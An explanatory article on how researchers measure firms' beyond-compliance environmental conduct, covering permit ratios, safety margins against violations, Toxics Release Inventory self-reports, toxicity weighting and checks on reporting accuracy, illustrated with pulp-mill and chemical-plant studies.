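# How studies measure beyond-compliance conduct and why the measures mislead

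## What beyond-compliance conduct is and what a study must measure

Beyond-compliance conduct is what a firm does for safety, the environment or society beyond what the law requires. For example, a factory might clean its waste water more thoroughly than its permit demands. Some researchers call this overcompliance. Economists, management scholars and students of regulation have written about it extensively since the 1990s, mostly in relation to pollution, to learn how much of it firms do and whether they profit from it. Hardly any of these researchers observe the extra effort directly. They use a proxy, something they can observe in place of the conduct they can't, and their answers depend a good deal on which proxy they choose.

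### An example from a pulp mill

Pulp mills, which turn wood into the raw material for paper, smell bad. In *Social License and Environment Protection*, Gunningham, Kagan and Thornton (2002) studied 14 of them in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, interviewing managers and, in most cases, regulators. One mill had spent $13 million on an odour-control system that the law did not require. It had once received 300 to 350 complaints a year about the smell, but received about 50 in the year of the interview. The managers said openly that they wanted to pacify the neighbours.

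That case is about as clear as any in the literature, but the same study also has a less clear one. For nine of the American and Canadian mills, Gunningham and colleagues could compare discharges into water with the limits in each mill's permit. In 1998–1999 the mills released on average 38 percent of the permitted biological oxygen demand (a standard measure of organic pollution) and 36 percent of the permitted suspended solids. These figures alone don't show why the mills stayed so far below their limits, because either of two motives that Gunningham and colleagues distinguish could produce them. A mill could be keeping a "margin of safety", so that it stays within its permit when something goes wrong. Or the low discharges could come from "good citizenship" spending, which the firm can't justify by the usual profitability calculations and undertakes for the sake of its reputation.

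### Four things a complete measure needs

**The legal baseline** is the conduct the law requires of a given firm at a given time. Kagan, Gunningham and Thornton (2003), in *Explaining Corporate Environmental Performance*, studied the same 14 mills and found that regulators tailor permits to each mill, so two mills in one state can face different limits. Requirements also change over time. Kagan and colleagues scored each mill's equipment partly on technologies that a 1998 federal rule would require American mills to install, or match in performance, by 2006. An American mill that already had them in 1999 was beyond compliance that year but only compliant in 2006. Such a mill may have acted voluntarily or may only have complied early. The difference matters because the mills had made many of their largest investments in response to rules that were pending or that managers expected.

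Often nobody has recorded the actual conduct. Harrison, in *Challenges in Evaluating Voluntary Environmental Programs*, cites a European Commission study of 137 voluntary agreements between industry and government, of which 118 did not oblige firms to report their monitoring results and 47 did not oblige them to monitor at all. Where records exist, they cover only some kinds of conduct. Kagan and colleagues confined their figures to water pollution, partly because they could not find comparable measures for air. Their figures therefore do not reflect the $13 million odour system at the mill that ranks first of twelve on suspended solids and sixth on oxygen demand.

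**The reason for the gap.** A firm may exceed the legal baseline because it chose to, because it fears enforcement, or as a side effect of saving money. Fear is common, but Gunningham, Thornton and Kagan (2005) interviewed managers in electroplating and chemicals for *Motivating Management* and found that the threat of punishment mattered far more to small and medium-sized firms than to large ones.

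A firm can also go beyond compliance as a side effect of saving money. *Toward a New Conception of the Environment-Competitiveness Relationship* (Porter and van der Linde, 1995) describes the Robbins Company, a Massachusetts jewellery maker that faced closure for violating its discharge permits. A treatment plant that would only have brought it into compliance cost about $500,000. Robbins instead bought a $220,000 closed-loop system that recycled the water, discharged nothing, and saved more than $115,000 a year. Any measure based on discharges would rank Robbins at the top of its industry, even though it had recently violated its permits.

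Harrison sorts the motives a little differently, into saving money, responding to pressure from customers or investors, and heading off regulation. She adds that evaluators of a voluntary programme typically do not know which of these motivates a firm, and that one firm may act on all three.

The legal baseline shows how far a firm goes beyond the law. To credit a programme or a subsidy with that extra distance, a researcher must also know what the firm would have done without it. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) test for its own voluntary schemes counts only changes that would not have occurred, or not as widely or as quickly, without the scheme. Harrison lists three possible comparisons, in order of rising difficulty: with a past year, with "business as usual", and with what some other policy would have achieved. Comparing conduct with a past year tends to overstate the programme's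 effect, because it includes every improvement that would have happened anyway.

That error can be large. *Do carbon offsets offset carbon?* (Calel, Colmer and colleagues, 2025) examined over 1,000 wind farms in India, some of which earned carbon offsets under the Clean Development Mechanism, a scheme that lets regulated polluters elsewhere buy such offsets to cover their own emissions. According to the London School of Economics' account of the method, the researchers looked for wind farms that developers had built without the subsidy, in the same place and year, and that were strictly less profitable than the subsidised ones. If the less profitable farm went ahead without the subsidy, the more profitable one did not need it. On this reasoning, at least 52 percent of the approved offsets went to projects that developers would very likely have built anyway. The figure is a lower bound because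 it leaves out subsidised farms that had no such farm nearby for comparison. The method needs a comparison project whose profitability the researcher can work out, and most studies of voluntary effort don't have one.

### Why researchers want the measure

Much of the interest goes back to Porter and van der Linde's article, which argued that well-designed environmental rules can prompt innovation that partly offsets, fully offsets or more than offsets the cost of compliance. This is the Porter hypothesis. Lanoie and Ambec's *Environmental policy, innovation and performance* repeats a useful division of it into a weak version (rules stimulate environmental innovation), a narrow one (flexible rules do so better than prescriptive ones) and a strong one (the savings exceed the cost of compliance). Critics immediately disputed the strong version. Karen Palmer and her co-authors compared about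 $102 billion of American spending on pollution control in 1992 with estimated offsets of less than $2 billion, as The Wilson Quarterly reported in *Do Green Regulations Pay?*. Two decades of testing have not settled the matter. In *The Impact of Environmental Regulation on Firm and Country Competitiveness*, Cohen and Tubb (2018) pooled over 2,000 estimates from 103 publications and found that the most likely result was no statistically significant effect.

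The Porter hypothesis concerns binding rules. A related question is whether effort that no rule requires is also profitable, and the pooled results lean towards yes. *CSR and firm profitability*, by Hirsch, Petersen and colleagues, found a small positive link between social and financial performance across 7,800 results from 512 studies, along with signs of publication bias towards significant findings. A smaller analysis of 82 studies, *Demystifying the impact of moderators in the corporate sustainability performance* (2026), also reports a positive link and finds no such bias. Both results are only as good as the measures in the underlying studies, because pooling averages out errors particular to each study but not errors they share. On the Porter hypothesis itself, Lah and Kotnik's *Empirical Evaluation of the Porter Hypothesis* (2025) reviewed 84 highly cited papers and found no uniformity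 in how they measured environmental performance, innovation or productivity.

### The usual proxies

Studies mostly rely on four proxies for beyond-compliance conduct. Some use the emissions that plants report. In the United States, these figures usually come from the Toxics Release Inventory (TRI), where industrial plants report their own yearly releases of listed toxic chemicals. Some use membership of a voluntary programme, run by a government or trade association, whose members promise to do more than the law requires. Some use certificates, above all for ISO 14001, a management-system standard that covers a firm's procedures but does not require any particular level of results. Many use ESG ratings, which are commercial scores of a firm's environmental, social and governance conduct, or the older KLD ratings, which mark each firm for listed "strengths" and "concerns".

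From none of these, taken alone, can a researcher read off where the law's demands stop and the firm's own effort starts.

### Validity, reliability and selection bias

Validity is the degree to which a measure captures what it is meant to capture. Researchers cannot observe the true quantity, so they check validity indirectly, by testing whether the measure agrees with other measures of the same thing, differs from measures of other things, and predicts later results that the real conduct should produce. Reliability is the degree to which a measure gives the same answer when someone repeats it or another rater applies it. A measure can be reliable without being valid, like a bathroom scale that always reads three kilos too high.

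The pulp-mill study by Kagan and colleagues illustrates these checks because it tried to score commitment, which is hard to measure. The researchers used their interviews to judge each mill's "environmental management style". They first tried to give each mill a single number but found it hard to agree on one, so they sorted the mills into five types, from Environmental Laggard to True Believer, with borderline cases in between. They report substantial agreement among the three of them on these types. They scored the mills before analysing the pollution data, so that a mill's clean record could not influence their opinion of its managers. Their agreement is evidence of reliability, although they present it as a gain in validity. Three people reading the same interviews can all be misled by the same persuasive manager. They also publish no statistic for the agreement.

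The evidence for the score's validity is fairly good but has some gaps. The score agrees with related measures, correlating at 0.67 with managers' own ratings of their water technology and at 0.53 with a checklist of installed equipment. A correlation of 1 would be perfect agreement, and 0 none. The score also correlated at 0.76 with control of oxygen demand, meaning that mills with greater commitment tended to have lower discharges. That correlation is high, but it comes from only twelve mills, and the usual approximation gives a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 0.33 to 0.93. For the other two pollutants, the article prints one pair of correlations in the text and a different pair in a footnote. The interviews and the discharge data also come from the same two years, so the correlations do not really test whether the score predicts later discharges.

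The style score does least well on the check against measures of other things. It also had a correlation of 0.62 with the parent company's profitability in the early 1990s, so it may partly reflect profits. Kagan and colleagues say that their sample is too small for the regression that might separate the two. The discharge figures do better on this check. Their correlation with the mill's level of production was close to zero, so low discharges were not simply a result of low production.

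Selection bias, a separate problem, arises because the firms that join, certify or report already differ from those that don't. Morgenstern, Pizer and Shih note in *Evaluating Voluntary Climate Programs in the US* that the decision to take part may be correlated with the outcome under study. If the firms that sign up were already cutting their emissions, members will outperform non-members even when the programme has no effect.

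Who chooses to join a programme can make it look either better or worse than it is. In an old dispute over energy-conservation schemes that Harrison recounts, one side held that the participants were those for whom saving energy was cheapest, so evaluations overstated the benefit. Keating replied that people join when they have most to gain from joining, and that without the scheme they would have done less than the non-participants used for comparison, so evaluations understated the benefit. Harrison thinks understatement is more likely where a scheme pays a subsidy, and overstatement where it offers only recognition, as most voluntary environmental programmes do. That seems right, but these are only tendencies, so a researcher studying a particular programme still has to find out who joined and what they were doing before.

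Selection can also affect the researcher's own sample. Kagan and colleagues found no true Laggard among their mills, and they note that laggards are apt to refuse access to social scientists.

### What goes into a score

These problems fit into one line of arithmetic:

observed score = required conduct + extra conduct + willingness to report + error

Required conduct is whatever the firm does because the legal baseline requires it. Extra conduct is what the firm does beyond compliance, and it is the only term most studies are meant to measure. Willingness to report is the amount by which the firm's choices about disclosure change the score. Disclosing either less or more can improve a score. A plant that leaves out a leak reports lower emissions, while a firm that publishes a great deal does better on a rating that gives credit for disclosure. Vidovic and Khanna (2011) chose their data with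 this term in mind. They cited evidence of strategic bias in voluntary reports of greenhouse gas reductions to the US government, and used the TRI instead because reporting to it is mandatory. Error is everything else that affects the score, such as faulty meters and clerical mistakes.

Two hypothetical plants each generate 1,000 tonnes of waste a year. A study scores each plant on how many tonnes it keeps out of the river, according to the plant's own report. Plant A has a permit for 100 tonnes, discharges 60 and reports 60. Plant B has a stricter permit for 50 tonnes and discharges exactly 50, but its report omits a 10-tonne leak and its meter reads 5 tonnes too low.

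| | Plant A | Plant B |
|---|---|---|
| Required conduct | 900 | 950 |
| Extra conduct | 40 | 0 |
| Willingness to report | 0 | 10 |
| Error | 0 | 5 |
| Observed score | 940 | 965 |

Plant B appears to outperform Plant A by 25 tonnes, although it did nothing beyond the law. Most of its lead comes from the stricter permit, so comparing each plant with its own limit would help a great deal. A would then score 40 and B 15, but B's 15 would still be entirely spurious. Repeated readings might reveal the meter's fault if it varies from one reading to the next, but not the leak, because B would leave it out every time. A second rater using the same report would get the same wrong number.

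## Setting the baseline: how far a firm stays inside the legal limit

The simplest way to compare a plant with its own limit is to calculate its permit ratio, which is its discharge divided by the amount its permit allows. A plant with a ratio above 1 exceeds its limit, and one with a ratio below 1 leaves part of its allowance unused. Plant A has a ratio of 0.60, and Plant B has a ratio of 0.70 based on the figures in its faulty report.

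The ratio requires a numerical limit and a measured discharge for the same plant over the same period. Under American water law, permits limit what a plant may pipe into a river, and large plants measure their own discharges and report them every month. EPA's Permit Compliance System, the database behind most of the studies below, stored those reports alongside the limits. The database covered roughly 8,500 major sources, about half of them factories and half sewage works, according to EPA's *Beyond Compliance* (2001), a volume of workshop papers. The Patuxent sewage works in Maryland, for instance, released about 8 milligrams of oxygen demand per litre when its permit allowed 20 to 30, depending on the season. The records have gaps, and GAO's *Clean Water Act* (2021), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, called on EPA to do more to assess and disclose the quality of its compliance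 data.

A permit may limit both the quantity and the concentration of a pollutant, each as an average and as a maximum, and the researcher has to pick one of these limits to measure against. Plants calculate quantity by multiplying concentration by estimated water volume, which adds error. The choice between average and maximum also matters, because EPA sets the limit on average concentration at roughly 40 percent of the limit on the maximum, and a plant that works mainly to keep its worst day under the maximum may end up with a low monthly average without trying to.

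### How large the gap is

McClelland and Horowitz (1999), in *The Costs of Water Pollution Regulation in the Pulp and Paper Industry*, found that pulp and paper mills released half of the oxygen demand their permits allowed. Bandyopadhyay and Horowitz, in the EPA volume, studied 2,530 plants, most of them sewage works. Shimshack and Ward (2008), in *Enforcement and Over-Compliance*, followed 251 large pulp, paper and paperboard mills in 28 states for 168 months. Their averages are close to those from nine of the mills described earlier.

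| Study | Plants | Period | Oxygen demand | Suspended solids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McClelland and Horowitz | US pulp and paper mills | 1992 | 0.50 | – |
| Bandyopadhyay and Horowitz, in the EPA volume | 2,530, mostly sewage works | 1992–1999 | 0.40 | – |
| Shimshack and Ward | 251 mills (242 for oxygen demand) | 1990–2004, without 1997 | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| Kagan and colleagues | 9 mills | 1998–1999 | 0.38 | 0.36 |

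The 1992 figure is total discharge over total allowance, so large mills count for more in it. The other rows average the ratios.

The sewage works had a mean ratio of 0.41, so on average they left well over half of their allowance unused. Most are public utilities with no customers to win over by looking green, which suggests that a low ratio at a paper mill is weak evidence of corporate virtue.

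McClelland and Horowitz estimated that the last ton of oxygen demand removed cost mills about $13,000 in 1992. If the legal limits were too loose to matter, that cost should have been close to zero, since no plant would pay to remove pollution that it may legally release. The mills were therefore paying to stay below their limits, though the estimate does not show why.

### The safety margin

A plant cannot control its discharge precisely. Treatment relies on microorganisms, whose activity varies with temperature and acidity, and many of the basins are outdoors. A plant that aimed for exactly its legal limit would exceed it about half the time, so a sensible manager aims lower.

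Suppose that a plant's monthly discharge follows a normal distribution, that its limit is 100, and that its manager accepts a 1 percent chance of exceeding the limit in any month. In a normal distribution, 1 percent of outcomes lie more than 2.326 standard deviations above the mean. The manager must therefore aim for

mean = 100 − 2.326 × standard deviation

| | Standard deviation | Mean it must aim for | Permit ratio |
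|---|---|---|---|
| Plant with poor control | 20 | 53.5 | 0.535 |
| Plant with good control | 10 | 76.7 | 0.767 |

Both managers take the same risk, and neither does anything beyond avoiding violations, but the plant with worse control appears to go much further beyond compliance. If it repaired its controls enough to halve its standard deviation, it could let its average discharge rise by 23 units without adding risk, and anyone using the permit ratio would report a decline in its environmental commitment.

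This calculation assumes a normal distribution for convenience. EPA presumes that discharges are log-normal, with a longer tail of high-discharge months. A plant with a mean of 53.5 and a standard deviation of 20 would then exceed its limit nearly 3 percent of the time, so it would have to aim for a lower mean.

Bandyopadhyay and Horowitz (2006), in *Do Plants Overcomply with Water Pollution Regulations?*, tested for the margin with monthly data from across the United States. Plants with more variable discharges had lower median discharges. For sewage works, the 2001 version relates the logarithm of a plant's median discharge to the standard deviation of its logged discharges. Among 952 works with a limit of 30 milligrams per litre, the coefficient was −0.95, meaning that a 0.1 increase in the standard deviation went with a median about 9 percent lower. The coefficient was −0.50 among 268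 works with a limit of 45. There was no detectable relationship among 239 works with a limit of 20, which the paper does not explain.

These coefficients are closer to zero than the theory suggests. If every plant had log-normal discharges and accepted a 1 percent risk, the coefficient would be −2.33. Either plants with more variable discharges accept more risk, or errors in measuring variability have moved the coefficients toward zero. Even in the group where they explain the most, variability and plant size together explain only 9 percent of the variation.

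Horowitz (2001), in *Over-compliance in Point Source Water Pollution*, concluded that most plants over-comply even after allowing for the margin they keep against random variation in their discharges. He analysed 764 plants whose discharges showed no lasting shift during the period, so that the effect of a new treatment works would not be mistaken for random variation. His model predicts that without any randomness these plants would discharge about 60 percent of what their permits allow. He also calculated each plant's probability of violating its limit, and the median was below 1 percent. He attributed the over-compliance mainly to pressure from the plants' communities, and suggested that it may also arise because managers find it hard to judge their own performance when discharges vary so much.

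That conclusion is plausible but less certain than it sounds. The 60 percent figure extrapolates to a plant with no variability, and no such plant exists. A cruder calculation points the other way. Across the 2,530 plants, the average standard deviation of the ratio was 0.25. Under the normal distribution, a 1 percent rule then implies a mean ratio of 1 − 2.326 × 0.25, or 0.42, close to the actual mean of 0.40. (Outliers and lasting changes inflate that standard deviation, which is a good reason to prefer Horowitz's restricted sample.) Accepting a 1 percent monthly risk also isn't obviously overcautious, because if months are independent, it amounts to an 11 percent chance of at least one violation a year. A manager who aims for a lower risk may be public-spirited or may just want to avoid trouble.

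The remedy is to divide a plant's headroom, the limit minus its mean discharge, by the standard deviation of its discharge. Both plants in the worked example then score 2.33, as they should. Bandyopadhyay and Horowitz similarly replace average discharge with an implied probability of violation. They find lower probabilities at plants in richer communities, which a uniform margin against fines would not produce. This is the best evidence in these studies that some of the gap reflects something other than the regulator, although Horowitz cautioned in 2001 that he could measure the community effects only imprecisely.

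### What a neighbour's fine does

Shimshack and Ward found that in the year after a state fined one mill, the permit ratio at other mills in that state fell by about 0.024, or roughly 6 percent of average discharges of oxygen demand and 8 percent of suspended solids. This suggests that mills do not keep discharges low purely for the public's benefit. The fines were rare and mostly small, with 39 in the whole period and a median of $9,000. The effect disappeared when the researchers randomly reassigned the fines among the mills.

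Mills well inside their limits reacted too, with discharges falling even at the 25th percentile, where a mill releases around 17 percent of the oxygen demand its permit allows. These mills had reason to react, because a mill that usually discharges far less than its limit can still violate it. About half of the violations for oxygen demand came from mills whose median ratio of discharge to limit was below 0.5.

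Shimshack and Ward conclude that ordinary economic incentives, not altruism, drive variation in over-compliance. They address only the variation and do not try to explain why average discharges are so low. A change of 0.024 is less than a twentieth of the distance between the average mill and its limit. The response may also differ elsewhere. *Certainty of Punishment*, a study of chemical plants between 1995 and 2001, found that where enforcement was weak, making punishment more likely or harsher could be counter-productive.

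### Equipment, joint treatment and rules to come

**Indivisible equipment.** Suppose a plant discharges 150, its limit is 100, and the only treatment unit on the market would bring it down to 40. The plant has to buy the unit to comply, and ends up with a ratio of 0.4. If this were the usual reason for low ratios, discharges should drop in a step when the equipment arrives and then stay level. Bandyopadhyay and Horowitz looked for such steps in the EPA data and mostly found gradual declines. Of the seven sewage works they chart, only one seems to show a step, and it was already far below its limit beforehand. The reaction to fines is also evidence that equipment isn't the whole explanation, because a mill that can cut its discharges within a year evidently has something to adjust.

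One treatment process often removes several pollutants, so a plant that struggles to meet one limit may stay well below another. Shimshack and Ward tested whether a mill's risk of violating one limit predicted how much it cut the other pollutant after another mill was fined. Mills at greater risk of violating their oxygen demand limit made larger cuts in suspended solids, but risk over suspended solids had no such effect on oxygen demand. Some of the over-compliance on suspended solids is therefore probably a by-product of treatment for oxygen demand. A researcher can check for this by calculating the ratio of discharge to limit for every pollutant in the permit and looking at the highest. This could change the results considerably, since Bandyopadhyay and Horowitz's preliminary look at other pollutants found no comparable over-compliance, though they had too few observations to analyse.

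**Expected rules.** A mill in Gunningham and colleagues' study cut the oxygen demand of its wastewater from about 15,000 pounds a day to about 10,000 between late 1990 and early 1994, and then to about 5,000 over the two years from October 1994. Its suspended solids also fell rapidly before a new permit arrived in November 1995. The researchers attribute the earlier reductions to bad publicity after Greenpeace activists draped a banner over the company's headquarters. They attribute the later ones at least partly to the tighter rules the company expected, yet all of the reductions look voluntary when measured against the old permit.

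The natural test is to recalculate the ratio against the coming limit, and to compare plants that expect a new rule with plants that don't. This check is essential when legal requirements are changing, as they are for AI developers. In 1991, British Columbia ordered its pulp mills to eliminate chlorinated organic compounds from their waste water by the end of 2002. The mills' discharges ranged from 0.6 to 6.0 kilograms per ton of pulp in 1991, and from 0.2 to 0.72 in 1998, four years before the deadline. American mills, which faced no such rule, cut theirs far less. But fewer American companies exported to Europe, where Greenpeace had organised a boycott of chlorine-bleached paper, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the rule from that of customer pressure.

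A regulator may also base a mill's limit on what the mill already emits and add some room, in which case the ratio mostly reflects the outcome of their negotiation. *How Did Ontario Pulp and Paper Producers Respond to Effluent Regulations, 1985-89?* addresses this with instrumental variables, which rely only on differences in the limits that do not stem from the mills' own emissions. It found that limits on suspended solids controlled emissions more effectively than limits on oxygen demand did.

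### Why the mills went further, and where there is no limit

None of these tests measures motives, so the interviews by Gunningham and colleagues are especially useful. Managers spoke of a "social license", meaning the acceptance of neighbours, activists and the wider public. Pressure from these groups led mills to spend on their reputations. It also made violations more embarrassing, which encouraged wider safety margins, so the same pressure can produce both kinds of gap.

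Kagan and colleagues compare two mills in Washington State. One stands on a city waterfront, in view of downtown offices, and its environmental manager met activist groups two or three times a month. The other is the main employer in a small company town. The city mill discharged 1,271 kilograms of oxygen demand a day, and the company-town mill discharged an estimated 4,726. This is only one pair, and the mills also differed in management, but they had the same state and federal regulators.

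The permit ratio misses some of the clearest voluntary effort because it can be calculated only where a permit sets a numerical limit. A Georgia mill spent money on the colour of its waste water, though its permit did not mention colour. American permits also had no numerical limit for chlorinated organics, so Kagan and colleagues measured those in kilograms per ton of pulp. That figure can be used to rank mills, but not to measure how far any of them went beyond the law. The cleanest mill, at 0.10 kilograms per ton, had decided in 1989 to cut chlorinated organics because European customers worried about dioxin in nappies.

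Researchers who have no legal limit to compare against sometimes measure spending instead. DeHart-Davis and Bozeman, also in the EPA volume, studied more than 500 companies' applications for federal air permits and treated higher application costs as a sign of probable over-compliance. Companies that hired consultants spent more. Some of that money may have paid for paperwork the law did not require, but extra paperwork does not necessarily make the air cleaner.

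## Using the emissions that firms report

Where no permit sets a limit, researchers can still compare how much plants release. For American industry, they mostly use the Toxics Release Inventory (TRI), which Congress created in the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act of 1986. The TRI covered nearly 650 chemicals and chemical categories in 2006, when 22,880 facilities reported 4.25 billion pounds of disposal and other releases, according to EPA's *2006 TRI Public Data Release*. It doesn't include legal limits, so researchers cannot calculate a permit ratio from it.

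### How a plant arrives at its figure

A plant normally has to report on a listed chemical if it employs at least ten full-time people and, in one year, manufactures or processes 25,000 pounds of the chemical or uses more than 10,000 pounds of it in some other way. EPA has set lower thresholds for some persistent chemicals, such as lead. The thresholds apply to the amount a plant handles, not the amount it releases. A plant that uses 9,900 pounds of a solvent and lets all of it evaporate doesn't have to report, but a plant that uses 50,000 pounds has to report even if it releases none.

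The law doesn't require plants to measure anything for the TRI. Plants without measurements may submit a reasonable estimate. One common method is a mass balance, in which the plant subtracts the amount of a chemical in its products from the amount it bought. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, considered the same method as a way to check reported releases. The estimate can be far off when the release is a small difference between two large numbers. Suppose a plant's records show that it bought 100,000 pounds of a chemical and that 98,000 went into products, so it reports a release of 2,000 pounds. If the purchase records are just 1 percent too high, the true release was about 1,000 pounds, or half the reported amount.

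Other plants multiply their output by an emission factor, which is a typical release per unit of output for that kind of process. The resulting figure rises and falls with production, so it can't show that a plant has become more careful unless someone changes the factor. Plants enter a code on the reporting form for how they arrived at each number, so a researcher who sees a sudden drop can check whether the method changed that year.

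Reporting errors sometimes make a plant look dirtier than it is. NACWA, an association of American wastewater agencies, compared TRI reports with the agencies' own monitoring of industrial customers. It found that plants were reporting acids as released when they had used them up neutralising other waste. Under EPA's instructions, they should have reported zero releases of those acids.

### Pounds or toxicity

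A researcher then has to add up very different chemicals. The TRI includes both methanol and phosgene, a gas armies have used as a weapon. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, dealt with this more carefully than most earlier studies. They assembled data on 3,606 plants for 1987–1996 to test whether members of Responsible Care, the American chemical industry's voluntary programme, improved faster than other firms.

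They weighted each chemical by the inverse of its "reportable quantity", the size of accidental spill at which federal law requires emergency action. A plant's score is the sum, over all its chemicals, of

pounds released ÷ reportable quantity

The reportable quantity is 1 pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol. Two hypothetical plants show how much the weights can change:

| | Release | Reportable quantity | Weighted score |
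|---|---|---|---|
| Plant C | 10,000 lb of isopropyl alcohol | 5,000 lb | 2 |
| Plant D | 50 lb of arsenic | 1 lb | 50 |

In pounds, C is 200 times dirtier than D. With the weights, D is 25 times dirtier than C.

EPA designed reportable quantities for emergencies, and other schemes rate the same chemicals quite differently. King and Lenox found a correlation of 0.43 between their weights and a newer set that EPA was developing. The correlation between the logarithm of their weights and a set from Purdue University, which considers only harm to humans, was 0.13. Squaring these correlations shows that the schemes share about 18 percent of their variation in the first case and less than 2 percent in the second.

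However, King and Lenox also report that the schemes agreed fairly well on plants' total releases, and that using the Purdue weights did not change their findings. This is probably because every scheme starts from the same pounds released, which differ enormously between plants. The choice of weights may therefore matter little to an average over thousands of plants, but it matters much more to the ranking of a single plant like D, which releases small amounts of something very toxic. Rerunning the analysis with another set of weights takes little effort and shows whether a result depends on the weights.

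### Totals or intensity, plant or firm

Total releases depend heavily on the size of a plant. King and Lenox therefore estimated, separately for each narrowly defined industry and each year, how much a plant of a given size would be expected to release:

expected emissions = a + b × size + c × size²

relative emissions = actual emissions − expected emissions

They then standardised the result. A positive score means that a plant releases more than its size and industry would predict.

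This method compares plants with their peers rather than with what the law requires, so a plant under strict rules can look clean without doing anything extra, as Plant B did. The average score is also zero by construction in every industry and every year, so the measure cannot show an industry improving as a whole. The chemical industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period. A plant that started at the average and cut its emissions by 30 percent while its peers halved theirs would appear to have got worse.

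The measure of plant size can also mislead. The TRI does not record how much a plant produces, only the ratio of each year's production to the previous year's. King and Lenox took the number of employees in 1996 from a commercial database and used those ratios to estimate plant size in earlier years. But a plant that replaces workers with machines has fewer employees, so its expected emissions fall and it looks dirtier even if it releases the same amount. King and Lenox acknowledge that Responsible Care members may have looked dirty partly because their workers were more productive.

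They scored each firm by averaging its plants' scores, weighted by each plant's share of production. Suppose a firm has one plant with 900 workers and a score of −0.5, and another with 100 workers and a score of +2.0. If production is proportional to employment, the firm scores −0.25 and looks cleaner than its peers. A simple average would give it +0.75 and make it look dirtier. The weighted score reasonably describes how the firm runs most of its operations, but it is of little use to people who live beside the smaller plant.

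A firm can also reduce its total emissions by selling its dirtiest plant, which the new owner may run exactly as before. Following individual plants over time avoids this error and is usually the better way to tell whether anyone changed their conduct.

### Reductions that exist only on paper

Because the thresholds depend on use, a small drop in use can end a plant's duty to report a chemical. Suppose a plant uses 10,400 pounds of a solvent and releases 30 percent of it, or 3,120 pounds. The next year it uses 9,800 pounds and releases 2,940. Its releases have fallen by 6 percent, but it no longer has to report, and a researcher who treats the missing report as zero will record a fall of 100 percent.

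King and Lenox calculate yearly improvement by dividing the fall in emissions by the mean of the two years' emissions. The plant's true improvement is 180 ÷ 3,030, or 0.06. With a zero in the second year, it becomes 3,120 ÷ 1,560, or 2, the highest score the formula allows, so such a case could greatly distort an average.

Bennear (2008), in *What Do We Really Know?*, studied this problem in Massachusetts, where plants also report how much of each chemical they use. She estimated that reporting thresholds could account for up to 40 percent of the state's reported decline in toxic releases. Researchers can check for the problem by repeating the analysis with only plants that were well above the threshold in both years. They can also calculate the result twice, first with a zero for each missing report and then with the largest release the plant could plausibly have had while staying under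 the threshold.

Changes in the rules can have the same effect. Plants below certain limits may file a short form that omits quantities. A December 2006 rule, examined in GAO's *EPA Actions Could Reduce Environmental Information Available to Many Communities*, let more plants use that form. The Environmental Working Group, a campaign group that opposed the change, calculated in *Stolen Inventory* that 274 California plants would stop giving details on about 595,000 pounds of chemicals a year. Congress reversed the rule in 2009. EPA has also changed the list of chemicals several times, so King and Lenox used only the 246 that the TRI had covered consistently.

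### Comparing the reports with air monitors

*Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (De Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared the air emissions that plants reported with concentrations of the same chemicals at EPA's pollution monitors. Plants had reported large drops in emissions, but the monitors did not always show similar drops in concentrations.

A mismatch between a plant's reported emissions and the readings at a nearby monitor is a warning sign, but it does not prove that the report is false. The monitor also measures pollution from traffic, other factories and sources farther upwind. If one plant accounts for a fifth of the toluene at a monitor and halves its emissions, the concentration there falls by only 10 percent, and an increase in traffic could easily offset that drop. The comparison is most informative for chemicals with few other sources nearby.

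De Marchi and Hamilton also looked at the first digits of the reported numbers. In many sets of figures that range from very small to very large, low first digits are more common than high ones. Benford's law gives the expected share of numbers that begin with the digit d as

log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

so about 30 percent begin with 1, 18 percent with 2 and fewer than 5 percent with 9. People who invent or guess numbers tend not to reproduce this pattern. De Marchi and Hamilton expected to find it in the reports only where the monitor readings themselves had a declining pattern of first digits, which is a sensible precaution. They concluded that plants were probably not reporting accurately on lead and nitric acid, both heavily regulated chemicals.

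The digit test can't identify which plants misreport or whether they report too much or too little. An unusual pattern of digits can also have an innocent explanation. For example, plants may report many releases below 1,000 pounds as a range, which EPA converts to a midpoint of 5, 250 or 750 pounds. A researcher who leaves these midpoints in the data will find too many numbers beginning with 2, 5 and 7.

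Air monitors can also understate pollution when people know their schedule. Some American monitors for particle pollution operate only one day in six, on dates that the EPA publishes in advance. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used daily satellite readings and found that air in the monitored areas was about 1.6 percent cleaner on the days when the monitors were on. The gap is small on average, but it was larger in areas that risked breaking federal air standards. A firm's emissions report can therefore agree with these monitors and still be wrong.

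EPA runs simpler checks, which researchers can copy. *TRI Data Quality* lists checks for plants that repeat the same quantities for more than two years, plants that have large amounts of volatile chemicals on site but report small releases to air, and plants that give significantly different data to other EPA programmes. A later version of the page describes calls to the plants with the largest increases or decreases since the previous year. These calls can catch a misplaced decimal point but are less likely to catch a plant that leaves out the same leak every year, as Plant B did.

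### Why researchers still use self-reports

Plant operators have some reason to report honestly. The 1986 act set fines of up to $25,000 a day for each reporting violation, and knowingly making a false statement to the federal government is a crime. The threat is limited because the law accepts reasonable estimates and it is hard to prove that an estimate was dishonest. It is still stronger than any legal threat that applies to a typical sustainability report.

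The data also go back to 1987, and trends in them can be accurate even when the levels are wrong. If a plant always reports 80 percent of its releases, and its true releases fall from 100 to 75, its reports fall from 80 to 60, which is also a 25 percent drop. This works only if the plant's bias stays the same. A plant that starts reporting more carefully will look dirtier just as its managers are taking its releases more seriously. King and Lenox raise that possibility about the members of Responsible Care.

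There is also evidence that the figures contain real information. *Fetal Exposures to Toxic Releases and Infant Health* (Currie and Schmieder 2008) linked TRI data to American birth and death records. Higher reported releases were associated with shorter pregnancies and lower birth weights, and releases of several chemicals thought to harm development were associated with more infant deaths. These patterns would be unlikely if plants had made up their numbers. The result supports using TRI data to compare places and years across the country, which is much easier than judging whether a particular plant went beyond the law.

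### Methane

Large American emitters report their greenhouse gases to a separate EPA scheme, the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program. Oil and gas companies have traditionally calculated much of their methane emissions by counting equipment and multiplying by standard emission factors. But a small number of sites with large leaks produce much of the methane, and this method cannot show which sites those are.

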